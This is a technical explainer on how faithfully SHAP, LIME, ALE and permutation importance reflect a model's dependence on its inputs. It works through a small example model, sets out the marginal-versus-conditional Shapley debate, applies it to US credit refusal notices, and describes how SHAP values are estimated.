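# How faithfully SHAP, LIME, ALE and permutation importance report a model's dependence on its inputs

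## What a feature attribution is and what it claims

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much a trained machine-learning model depends on each of its inputs. The model is a function that takes several numbers describing a case, called features, and returns one number, called its prediction or output. A bank's credit model, for instance, takes an applicant's income, age and existing debt and returns an estimated chance of default. A training procedure adjusts the function on past cases until its outputs fit the known outcomes. The result can be a vote among a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of internal numbers. Attribution methods are used to find out which features drove a prediction, because people usually can't tell this by inspecting the model itself.

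A model f with d features turns an input x = (x1, …, xd) into a number f(x), and an attribution gives each feature a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the scores for a single prediction as dividing credit or blame among the features. SHAP, LIME, accumulated local effects (ALE) and permutation importance are four common ways to produce the scores. All four can treat the model as a black box, feeding it altered inputs and recording its outputs, so they work on a neural network as well as on a linear formula. Whether to believe the scores depends on their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect the model's behaviour, regardless of what a person finds plausible.

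### Why people ask which inputs matter

One reason to compute feature attributions is to debug a model, which can do well on test data because of a pattern that will vanish once the model is in use. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model trained on such data looks accurate, and someone who saw only its predictions would not notice the problem, but they could if "patient ID" appeared near the top of a list of important features.

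They found something similar in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's scores highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On separately collected webpages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after a clean-up that removed many such words, reached 69.0% on the webpages but 88.6% on the original test posts, so choosing by test accuracy would have favoured the model that did worse on the webpages.

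To see whether attributions help people notice this kind of shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same ten with LIME's highlights. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Some of that change may come from seeing the pictures a second time, since no comparison group saw them twice without highlights.

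United States law gives lenders a reason to ask which inputs a model depends on. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. According to the rule's official interpretations, the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used. For example, if the system used "age of automobile", the lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau quoted this passage in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), and concluded that using a complicated model does not exempt a lender. A footnote to the circular adds that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation. The Bureau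 withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library entry, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not change the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

Financial firms already use these tools. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a 2024 survey of UK financial institutions in which feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation techniques. It also warns supervisors that an explanation may not match the model's actual decision, and that there is no generally accepted metric for checking whether it does.

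People also use attributions to check whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied how much COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, relies on race and sex. They could not run COMPAS, so they fitted a broad class of substitute models to published scores from Broward County, Florida, and calculated how much a substitute could rely on race and sex while still predicting the COMPAS score fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies are probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion holds only if at least one substitute that predicts well relies on those features to the same degree as COMPAS, which nobody outside the company can check.

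### What a score can be a score of

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a sample explanation for insurance customers from an international association of insurance supervisors, in which driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The 40% could be a share of the premium itself or of the gap between this premium and an average one. The customer also cannot tell whether the figures describe her own case or the insurer's customers in general.

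A local attribution concerns one prediction, while a global attribution concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, make the same distinction and add that some methods serve both purposes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and regulators to care mostly about the global picture, and a customer whose application was refused to care about the local one. Neither kind of attribution can replace the other. Suppose a credit model takes account of a guarantor's house only when the applicant has no credit history. The house may determine the prediction for those few applicants but have little effect over the whole loan book.

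Scores also differ in whether they measure the change in the model's output when a feature changes or the change in its error, meaning how far its outputs are from the true outcomes. Breiman's *Random Forests* gave an early example of an error score. The model predicted the party of each of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues, and its error tripled when Breiman scrambled the votes on issue 4. Fisher and colleagues turn the same idea into a ratio called model reliance, which is the expected error with the feature scrambled divided by the expected error with it intact. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the expected error.

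A feature can strongly affect a model's output without affecting its average error. Suppose an outcome y equals a feature a, and a badly trained model returns a + b, where b is random noise with the same spread as a and no relation to it. The output responds to b exactly as strongly as to a. Shuffling the b column gives each case another case's noise, but the average error stays the same because the new noise is as irrelevant to y as the old. An error-based score therefore gives b no importance, even if b was the reason an applicant was refused.

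A model's use of a feature can also differ from the feature's role in the world. Breiman trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on a diabetes dataset. Its error scores ranked variable 2 first by a wide margin and variable 8 second. Yet a forest that used variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding variable 8 lowered it only to 29.4%. Variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, and the full forest drew on both, so variable 8's high score is a fair description of that forest. But it would be wrong to conclude that variable 8 adds much to what variable 2 already reveals about diabetes. Fisher and colleagues prefer the word "reliance" to "importance" partly to keep these two readings separate.

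A score also doesn't predict what would happen if somebody changed the feature in real life. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to chosen reference data, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and the results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. For example, savings may have a high score in a credit model, but an applicant who takes out a loan to increase her savings also increases her debt, which the model uses too.

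### Correlation, interaction and absent features

Two features are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, as height and weight do. Correlation makes credit hard to assign because different models can fit the same data about equally well, some using one feature and some the other. Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. In a model of crop yields, for example, extra fertiliser might raise the prediction only where there is enough rain. Interactions also make credit hard to assign, because neither feature has a single effect that is independent of the other.

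A more practical difficulty is how to leave a feature out. The natural way to measure what income contributes is to compare the prediction with income to the prediction without it, but most models cannot run with a missing input. The applicant's own income is therefore swapped for a replacement value, such as the average income of all applicants. Sarpong and Commey list other common choices, including zero and random draws from the training data. Each choice compares the case with a different reference point, so the scores for the same model and applicant can differ.

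Carelessly replacing the values of correlated features creates off-data inputs, which are combinations of values unlike anything in the training data, such as a height of 195 cm with a weight of 40 kg. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points scattered tightly around the line x2 = x1. To find the average prediction at x1 = 0.3, the partial dependence plot (PDP), then the standard method, sets x1 to 0.3 for every point and leaves each x2 unchanged. Most of the resulting inputs fall away from the line, where there are no data. A simple formula of the right form might still predict sensibly there, but a flexible model such as a regression tree cannot be expected to, because no training data constrained its output there. The average then mixes well-supported predictions with arbitrary ones.

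### The four methods

Permutation importance, the oldest of the four, is the rise in a model's error when one feature's column is shuffled. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, and *Permutation feature importance*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, now describes it for any fitted model. LIME, from February 2016, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of one case and reports the simple model's weights. ALE, which Apley posted in December 2016, builds a curve for each feature by summing small changes in prediction within narrow ranges of that feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, May 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

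LIME and SHAP are local in their basic form, and ALE and permutation importance are global. Only permutation importance, in its usual form, measures error. ALE is the only one of the four that produces a curve instead of a score, so an analyst who wants one number per feature has to summarise the curve, for example by taking the difference between its highest and lowest values.

### The example model

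With a real model nobody has the right answer to hold an attribution against. A small model with a known formula gets round this. If a method misreports such a model, the fault lies with the method or with the way somebody has read its scores. Success is weaker evidence, since a method can handle four features and still fail on four hundred. The example model is

f(x) = 2·x1 + 0·x2 + x3·x4

All four features have mean 0 and variance 1. x1 and x2 are jointly Gaussian (their values follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of 0.9, while x3 and x4 are independent of each other and of everything else. The average output is 0. The term 2·x1 averages 0, and so does the product of x3 and x4, because the average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages.

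The case to explain is x = (1, 1, 1, 1), where every feature is one standard deviation above its mean. The output is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is 3 more than the average prediction. The x1 term contributes 2 of this difference, and the product of x3 and x4 contributes 1.

The model never uses x2, so changing it while holding the other features fixed leaves the output the same. The features x3 and x4 affect the output only through their product. When x4 is 0, x3 has no effect. When x4 is 1, raising x3 by one unit raises the output by one, and when x4 is −1, it lowers the output by one. If the product contributes one unit to the output, the formula doesn't determine how to divide that unit between x3 and x4.

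Someone who had only a table of inputs and outputs, and looked for features that correlate with the output, would badly misjudge which features the model uses. The output has variance 4 + 1 = 5 and its covariance with x2 is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so its correlation with x2 is 1.8/√5, or about 0.80, even though the model ignores x2. Its correlation with x3, which the model uses, is exactly 0 because the positive and negative effects of x3 cancel over the values of x4.

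Off-data inputs are easy to produce here as well. For example, x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 are each ordinary values, but the difference x1 − x2 has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a difference of 2 is roughly 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. The example model's formula still applies to such an input, but a model fitted to data from the same distribution would have almost no examples there to learn from. The definition includes no true outcomes, so computing an error score requires adding an outcome y.

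## Deciding which kind of dependence the scores should report

A faithful attribution for the example model could give x2 a score of 0, because the model ignores x2, or 0.9, because knowing x2 makes the output much easier to predict. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how much the model uses x2 and the second measures how well x2 predicts the output. The general definition of faithfulness doesn't specify which to measure, so whoever produces an attribution has to choose first.

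### What faithfulness does and doesn't require

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Black-box methods cannot guarantee this, because two programs can compute the same function by different steps. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, require only that an explanation accurately represent the model's behaviour for a particular input, which black-box methods can do.

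Plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, is separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject user performance and human ratings as evidence of faithfulness. By that standard, the students who noticed the snow behind the wolves showed that LIME's highlights were useful, but only the researchers' knowledge of the classifier showed that the highlights were accurate.

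Jacovi and Goldberg also list Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper among those that mix the two ideas. Lundberg and Lee compared attributions with people's own explanations and found much stronger agreement for Shapley values than for LIME. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) cites this result in SHAP's favour. The result is evidence that SHAP is plausible. Similarly, the analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave their highest rating for clarity to a variant of SHAP that draws each absent feature independently of the others, even though this makes unrealistic combinations of values more common.

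Faithfulness also differs from stability, which means giving similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Some researchers call an unstable method unfaithful, but a decision tree can send two nearly identical applicants down different branches and reach the same output from different features, so a faithful method should explain them differently. A method that returned the same scores for every case would be perfectly stable but useless. Simplifying an explanation can also make it less faithful, since a list of three features is easy to read but leaves out most of what a model with fifty influential features does.

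No short list of numbers can reproduce a complicated model exactly, so a critic can always find an input where an attribution misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg think collecting such counterexamples is unproductive. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or region of inputs, and whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

### Four meanings of "depends on"

The example model is simple enough that we can calculate four kinds of dependence exactly. For the case x = (1, 1, 1, 1), the first is how far the output falls when a single feature changes from 1 to its average of 0 and the others stay fixed. The second is how far the expected output rises when we start with no information about the case and learn that a single feature equals 1. The third is how much accuracy a model loses without the feature. If the true outcome y equals f(x), this loss is the squared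 error of the best possible model that uses only the other three features. The fourth is the local slope, the rate at which the output changes as the feature moves slightly from its current value.

| Kind of dependence | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when the feature alone goes from 1 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in expected output on learning that the feature is 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
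| Squared error of the best model without the feature | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Local slope | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Learning that x2 = 1 changes the expected output by 1.8 because it implies an expected x1 of 0.9. Learning x3 alone does not change the expected output, since x4 is as likely to be negative as positive. The accuracy row reverses the order of x1 and x3 because no other input can replace x3, whereas x2 can largely replace x1. A model without x1 is left with an error of only 4 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.76.

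The slope matches the first row only because the example model is a straight line in each feature when the other features are held fixed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-feature model where the two differ, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the slope is 0. Moving x to its average of 0 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The Shapley value is 2, because the output is 2 and the average output over all cases is 0. Someone who took the positive Shapley value as a reason to raise x further would lower the output.

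### The dispute over Shapley values

SHAP reveals a case's features one at a time, records how the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Until all the features are revealed, the hidden ones need substitute values. Marginal replacement draws these values from the dataset without regard to the features already revealed, while conditional replacement draws only values that fit the revealed features.

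With marginal replacement, x1 in the example model scores 2 and x2 scores 0. Revealing x1 = 1 raises the expected value of 2·x1 from 0 to 2 whether or not x2 was revealed earlier, and revealing x2 never changes that expected value. With conditional replacement, the credit each feature gets depends on the order. If x1 is revealed first, it gets 2 and x2 gets 0. If x2 is revealed first, it gets 1.8 and x1 gets the remaining 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of (2 + 0.2)/2 = 1.1 for x1 and (0 + 1.8)/2 = 0.9 for x2. With either method, x3 and x4 score 0.5 each and the four scores add up to 3, the difference between this output and the average output.

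Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the 0.9 a mistake. In their own, starker example, the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, and the two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each a score of 1/4, although the formula doesn't use x2. They argue that the numbers fed into a program are the causes of its output, whatever relations hold between the real quantities behind them. Feeding in a new value for one input doesn't alter the others, so the others should keep their ordinary distribution, which is marginal replacement. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal replacement only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the right quantity and that attempts to improve on it make SHAP worse.

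Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn the same intuition into a requirement called Dummy, under which a feature that never affects the model's output must score zero. They trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and training dropped seven of the features. Conditional SHAP still gave those seven non-zero scores. If a lender deliberately kept a protected attribute out of a model, conditional SHAP could likewise give that attribute a non-zero score, and an auditor might conclude that the model was using it.

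Sundararajan and Najmi also found a practical problem with conditional replacement when features are continuous. The obvious method is to average the model's output over training cases that match the revealed values. But often no other case has exactly the same value for even one continuous feature, so revealing any one feature identifies the case, and all the features get equal scores. Including near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

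Aas and colleagues take the opposite position. They argue that when only some of a case's features are known, the best guess at the model's output given those features, which is the conditional expectation, should stand in for the output. They warn that features in real data are rarely independent, and that when features are strongly correlated, marginal replacement can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. But they judge how wrong an explanation is by its distance from the conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same problem with the marginal target. They measured errors in linear models against a feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal SHAP value of a linear model. Because each set of experiments assumes its own target, neither can show which target is right.

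Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make a better case for conditional replacement. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the sex input. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores for the two networks stayed similar. The zero is accurate because the retrained network ignores the sex input. But if the original network treated men and women differently, the retrained one still does so for almost all of the data, and an auditor who relied on marginal SHAP would miss it.

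Frye and colleagues also connect conditional SHAP to accuracy. They predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, each recording whether a person had used some other drug, and trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 possible subsets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the conditional SHAP scores of a single forest trained on all ten. They prove that the two should agree when a model predicts about as well as the data allow, but this guarantee does not extend to poor models.

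They also object that marginal replacement creates inputs outside the data distribution. In one experiment, they built outliers with 20 features, where the first five broke a pattern that the other fifteen followed. Marginal SHAP failed to rank those five highest in a quarter to two thirds of cases, depending on the noise, because the inputs created by replacement were often outliers themselves.

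I think most of this disagreement comes down to whether a model's behaviour on inputs that never occur counts as its behaviour.

Frye and colleagues treat two functions that agree on all real data as the same model, while Janzing and colleagues treat them as different models. Ignoring the difference is reasonable if the data will always look like the training data. But the difference affects real decisions if one input could change while the others stay the same, for example through a data-entry error.

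Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of feature importance with either kind of replacement. They call the choice a catch-22 because marginal replacement brings in impossible inputs, while conditional replacement requires a second model of how the features relate. Conditional scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. Adding an exact copy of x4 to the example model's data raises the conditional score of x3 from 1/2 to 2/3 and gives x4 and its copy 1/6 each, although the model and its outputs are unchanged. With marginal replacement, the unused copy scores 0 and the other scores do not change.

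The field hasn't settled on a convention. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard. Analysts should therefore check which version a package computes. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the form of SHAP for tree models, default to the marginal version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

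### Choosing by use

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data", so the choice depends on which the user wants to learn about.

Chen and colleagues first show the difference between marginal and conditional SHAP on health records of 25,535 people from NHANES, a United States survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but left out body mass index (BMI). Marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit. Conditional SHAP, with BMI included among the features to explain, gave it some credit and lowered the other features' scores, because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. They suggest that this could help detect a model that relies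 indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers excluded, though they note that a simple correlation analysis could do that too.

To test a case where the question is about the model itself, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly the amount by which setting it to the average lowers them. The test confirms that marginal SHAP measures how the model's output responds when a feature is changed, but it can't show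 that real applicants could change one feature without changing others.

Their third test concerns scientific discovery, where the model is only a means of learning about the world. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP assigned importance to relevant genes that the Lasso had dropped.

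In Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing the model worked about as well as switching from marginal to conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP recovered more of the true genes when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights across correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating what conditional SHAP needed took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

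Marginal SHAP is often called "interventional", which can mislead because the intervention changes the numbers fed to the program, not the person or thing they describe. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" for scores that also account for how features affect each other in the world. Suppose that, in the example, raising x2 by one unit in real life causes x1 to rise by 0.9. The model's output would then rise by 1.8. If some third factor drives both features instead, raising x2 would not change the output. The correlation is 0.9 in both cases, so the data table alone is not enough to determine which one holds.

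### What a measure of faithfulness has to fix

Choosing a kind of dependence narrows down what would make an attribution faithful, but measuring faithfulness requires further choices. Shanklin and colleagues identify three: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the model's response, and how to pool the results into one number. They rewrite eight published measures in terms of these choices and show that measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

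In the example model, whether the marginal or the conditional scores are more accurate depends on the test and on how the errors are measured. The marginal scores for x1 and x2 are 2 and 0, and the conditional scores are 1.1 and 0.9. Each score can be read as a prediction of how far the output will fall when that feature alone changes. If the test sets each feature to its overall average of 0, the output falls by 2 for x1 and by 0 for x2, exactly as the marginal scores predict. If the test instead sets each feature to 0.9, the value expected from the other feature, the output falls by 0.2 for x1 and by 0 for x2. The marginal scores are then off by 1.8 and 0, and the conditional scores by 0.9 each. Both pairs of scores have the same average error, but the conditional scores have a smaller worst error and a smaller average squared error.

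An explanation that only lists features is ambiguous. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a past default or a bankruptcy, and an applicant has both. An explanation that lists only the default passes a test that keeps the default and removes every other feature, because the model still refuses. It fails a test that removes the default and checks whether the decision changes, because the bankruptcy is still enough for a refusal. The explanation is correct if it means the default was enough for a refusal, but incorrect if it means the refusal depended on the default.

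Shanklin and colleagues infer that the requirement of faithfulness is not fully specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but it can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a row of scores or a list of features doesn't make one. On this view, measures of faithfulness won't converge as measurement improves, because they measure different things. People who use an explanation have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. Their analysis covers only explanations of single predictions and tests that leave the model fixed, so it excludes tests that retrain the model without a feature.

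### Notices to refused borrowers

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that United States lenders must send to applicants they refuse. The reasons must be factors that the lender's system scored, so a notice based on the example model could not list x2. This requirement rules out conditional SHAP unless the lender filters its results. Regulation B's official interpretations forbid leaving out a principal reason but don't prescribe a method for finding one.

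Shanklin and colleagues' test case is a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then divides the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved profile among these factors, using Baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP that takes replacement values from one fixed reference profile. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

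The reference profile is the easier choice to justify. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approved her, so the comparison should be with somebody the lender would approve. The official interpretations give the similar example of comparing her with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, which also shows her where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor, which could be far above the passing score.

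Interactions are harder to score. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor a score of 2, so a notice listing the two highest-scoring factors would include delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

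Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but the notice to the applicant with both a default and a bankruptcy could then omit both, because correcting either one alone would have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both applicants. They ask a lender that ranks factors by Shapley shares to explain why those shares should decide what a notice discloses. A lender could at least check whether correcting any other single factor would have a larger effect than correcting the ones it has chosen.

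### From the question to the kind of dependence

Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional replacement agree when all the features are independent, so an analyst with such data doesn't need to choose between them. Features in real data are seldom independent, so the table below shows which kind of dependence to report for common questions.

| What the user wants to know | Dependence to measure | Result in the example model |
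|---|---|---|
| Which inputs produced this output? | Response to changing inputs, with marginal replacement | x1 scores 2, x2 scores 0 |
| Which reasons should a lender give a refused applicant? | The same, with replacement values from an applicant who just passed, plus a check of single corrections | x2 can never be a reason |
| Which features carry information about the output, including features the model leaves out? | Change in expected output, with conditional replacement | x1 scores 1.1, x2 scores 0.9 |
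| Which features does a new model need in order to predict well? | Loss of accuracy after refitting without the feature | 0.76 for x1, 0 for x2, 1 for x3 |
| Which features does this model need for its accuracy? | Rise in error when the feature's column is shuffled, without refitting | No rise for x2 |
| What would a very small change to one input do? | Local slope | 2 for x1, 0 for x2 |
| What would happen if a person changed something in real life? | Effect under a causal model of the features | Unknown without knowing why x1 and x2 are correlated |

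## Computing SHAP values

An analyst who wants to know which inputs produced a particular output needs marginal SHAP values. These can be calculated by hand for the example model, but most real models have too many features, so software either estimates the values by sampling or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model. The results depend on settings that users often leave at their defaults.

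### The game and the average over orders

SHAP treats the features of a single case as players in a game and divides the game's payoff among them. Each set S of revealed features has a payoff v(S). With marginal replacement, v(S) is the model's average output when the hidden features take their values from the rows of a reference dataset, called the background data.

For the example model at x = (1, 1, 1, 1), v(S) starts at 0, gains 2 if S contains x1, and gains 1 if S contains both x3 and x4. Revealing x3 without x4 adds nothing because x4 averages 0, and revealing x2 never adds anything.

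A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in v when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features. Four features can be revealed in 24 orders. In all of them, x1 adds 2 and x2 adds 0. Revealing x3 adds 1 if x4 has already been revealed and 0 otherwise. Since x4 comes before x3 in half of the orders, x3 has a Shapley value of 0.5, and so does x4 by the same reasoning.

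Lundberg and Lee write the same average as a sum over sets:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum covers every set S that does not contain feature i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x3, only the sets containing x4 matter. The sets {x4}, {x1, x4} and {x2, x4} each have weight 1/12, and {x1, x2, x4} has weight 1/4. These weights add up to 1/2, as before.

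When a group of features adds an amount to v only if all of them are revealed, the Shapley value splits that amount equally among them. The scores alone don't show that such a split took place. The model g(x) = 2·x1 + 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 has no interactions, but its scores for this case are the same as the example model's (2, 0, 0.5 and 0.5). Setting x3 to 0 lowers the output of g by 0.5 and that of the example model by 1, so someone who read x3's score as the effect of removing it would be right about g but would underestimate the effect in the example model by half.

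Scores for other cases can reveal the difference between the example model and g. At x = (1, 1, 1, −1), the score of x3 is −0.5 in the example model but still 0.5 in g. In a model without interactions, a feature's marginal score depends only on its own value. A plot of x3's scores against its values would therefore reveal the interaction, because cases with the same x3 would have different scores.

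### The four axioms

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the payoff that satisfies four axioms.

| Axiom | Meaning for a model | In the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the output minus the average output | 2 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 |
| Symmetry | Two features that raise v equally, whichever others are revealed, score the same | x3 and x4 both score 0.5 |
| Dummy | A feature that never changes v scores 0 | x2 scores 0 |
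| Additivity | If a model is the sum of two models, its scores are the sums of theirs | The scores of 2·x1 and of x3·x4 can be computed separately and added |

Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from a slightly different list of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features.

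The efficiency axiom rules out some otherwise reasonable alternatives to the Shapley value. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) discusses one, the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight and satisfies the other three axioms. If the example model had a product of three independent features instead of two, each feature would add 1 only when the other two were already revealed. The Shapley value would then give each feature 1/3, while the Banzhaf value would give each 1/4 and leave a quarter of the product's contribution unassigned.

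The axioms govern how v is divided among the features but leave the choice of v open. With conditional replacement, revealing x2 changes v, so its score of 0.9 satisfies the dummy axiom. Chen and colleagues point out that this score violates only a stricter requirement about the model's formula. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the usual definition by defining v(S) as the variance of the output when the features in S stay fixed and the others vary slightly around the case. Its scores also satisfy the axioms, but they measure how much each feature reduces uncertainty near the case. An analyst who cites the axioms to defend a set of scores therefore still has to justify the choice of v.

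### Estimating the values by sampling

Computing SHAP values exactly requires calculating v for every set of features. Four features have 16 sets, but 30 have about a billion, and the model has to run on every background row for each set.

One solution is to sample orders. The software draws a random order and a random background row, then switches the row's values to the case's values one at a time in that order and records how much the output changes at each step. Over many draws, the average change for each input approaches its Shapley value. In the example model, a single draw for x3 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the average of 100 draws is typically off by about 0.13. The error halves only when the number of draws quadruples, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 17,500 draws.

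Lundberg and Lee's own method, KernelSHAP, treats the problem as a regression. It fits an additive formula, φ₀ plus the scores of the revealed features, to the values of v(S). Each set has the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three have a weight of 1/4 and sets of two have a weight of 1/8. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the formula must match v exactly there, which guarantees efficiency. Lundberg and Lee prove that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

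For the example model, the regression over all the sets returns the coefficients 2, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The fitted formula predicts 0.5 too much whenever exactly one of x3 and x4 is revealed. This error comes from the interaction between x3 and x4, and software that returns only the coefficients doesn't show it.

Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needs fewer runs of the model than sampling feature orders to reach similar accuracy. With many features, however, it can use only a sample of the feature sets. The usual approach is to draw sets in proportion to their weights and always include the empty and full sets, as *shapr* (2025) describes for the R and Python package of that name.

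Paired sampling makes the estimates much more accurate. Each time the software draws a set of features, it also includes the set of all the remaining features. Three pairs are enough to solve the example model exactly. In the first pair, v is 2 for {x1} and 1 for {x2, x3, x4}. The scores add up to 3, so the difference of 1 must equal φ₁ − (3 − φ₁), which gives φ₁ = 2. The same calculation gives φ₂ = 0, since v is 0 for {x2} and 3 for its complement, and φ₃ = 0.5, since v is 0 for {x3} and 2 for its complement. This leaves 0.5 for x4.

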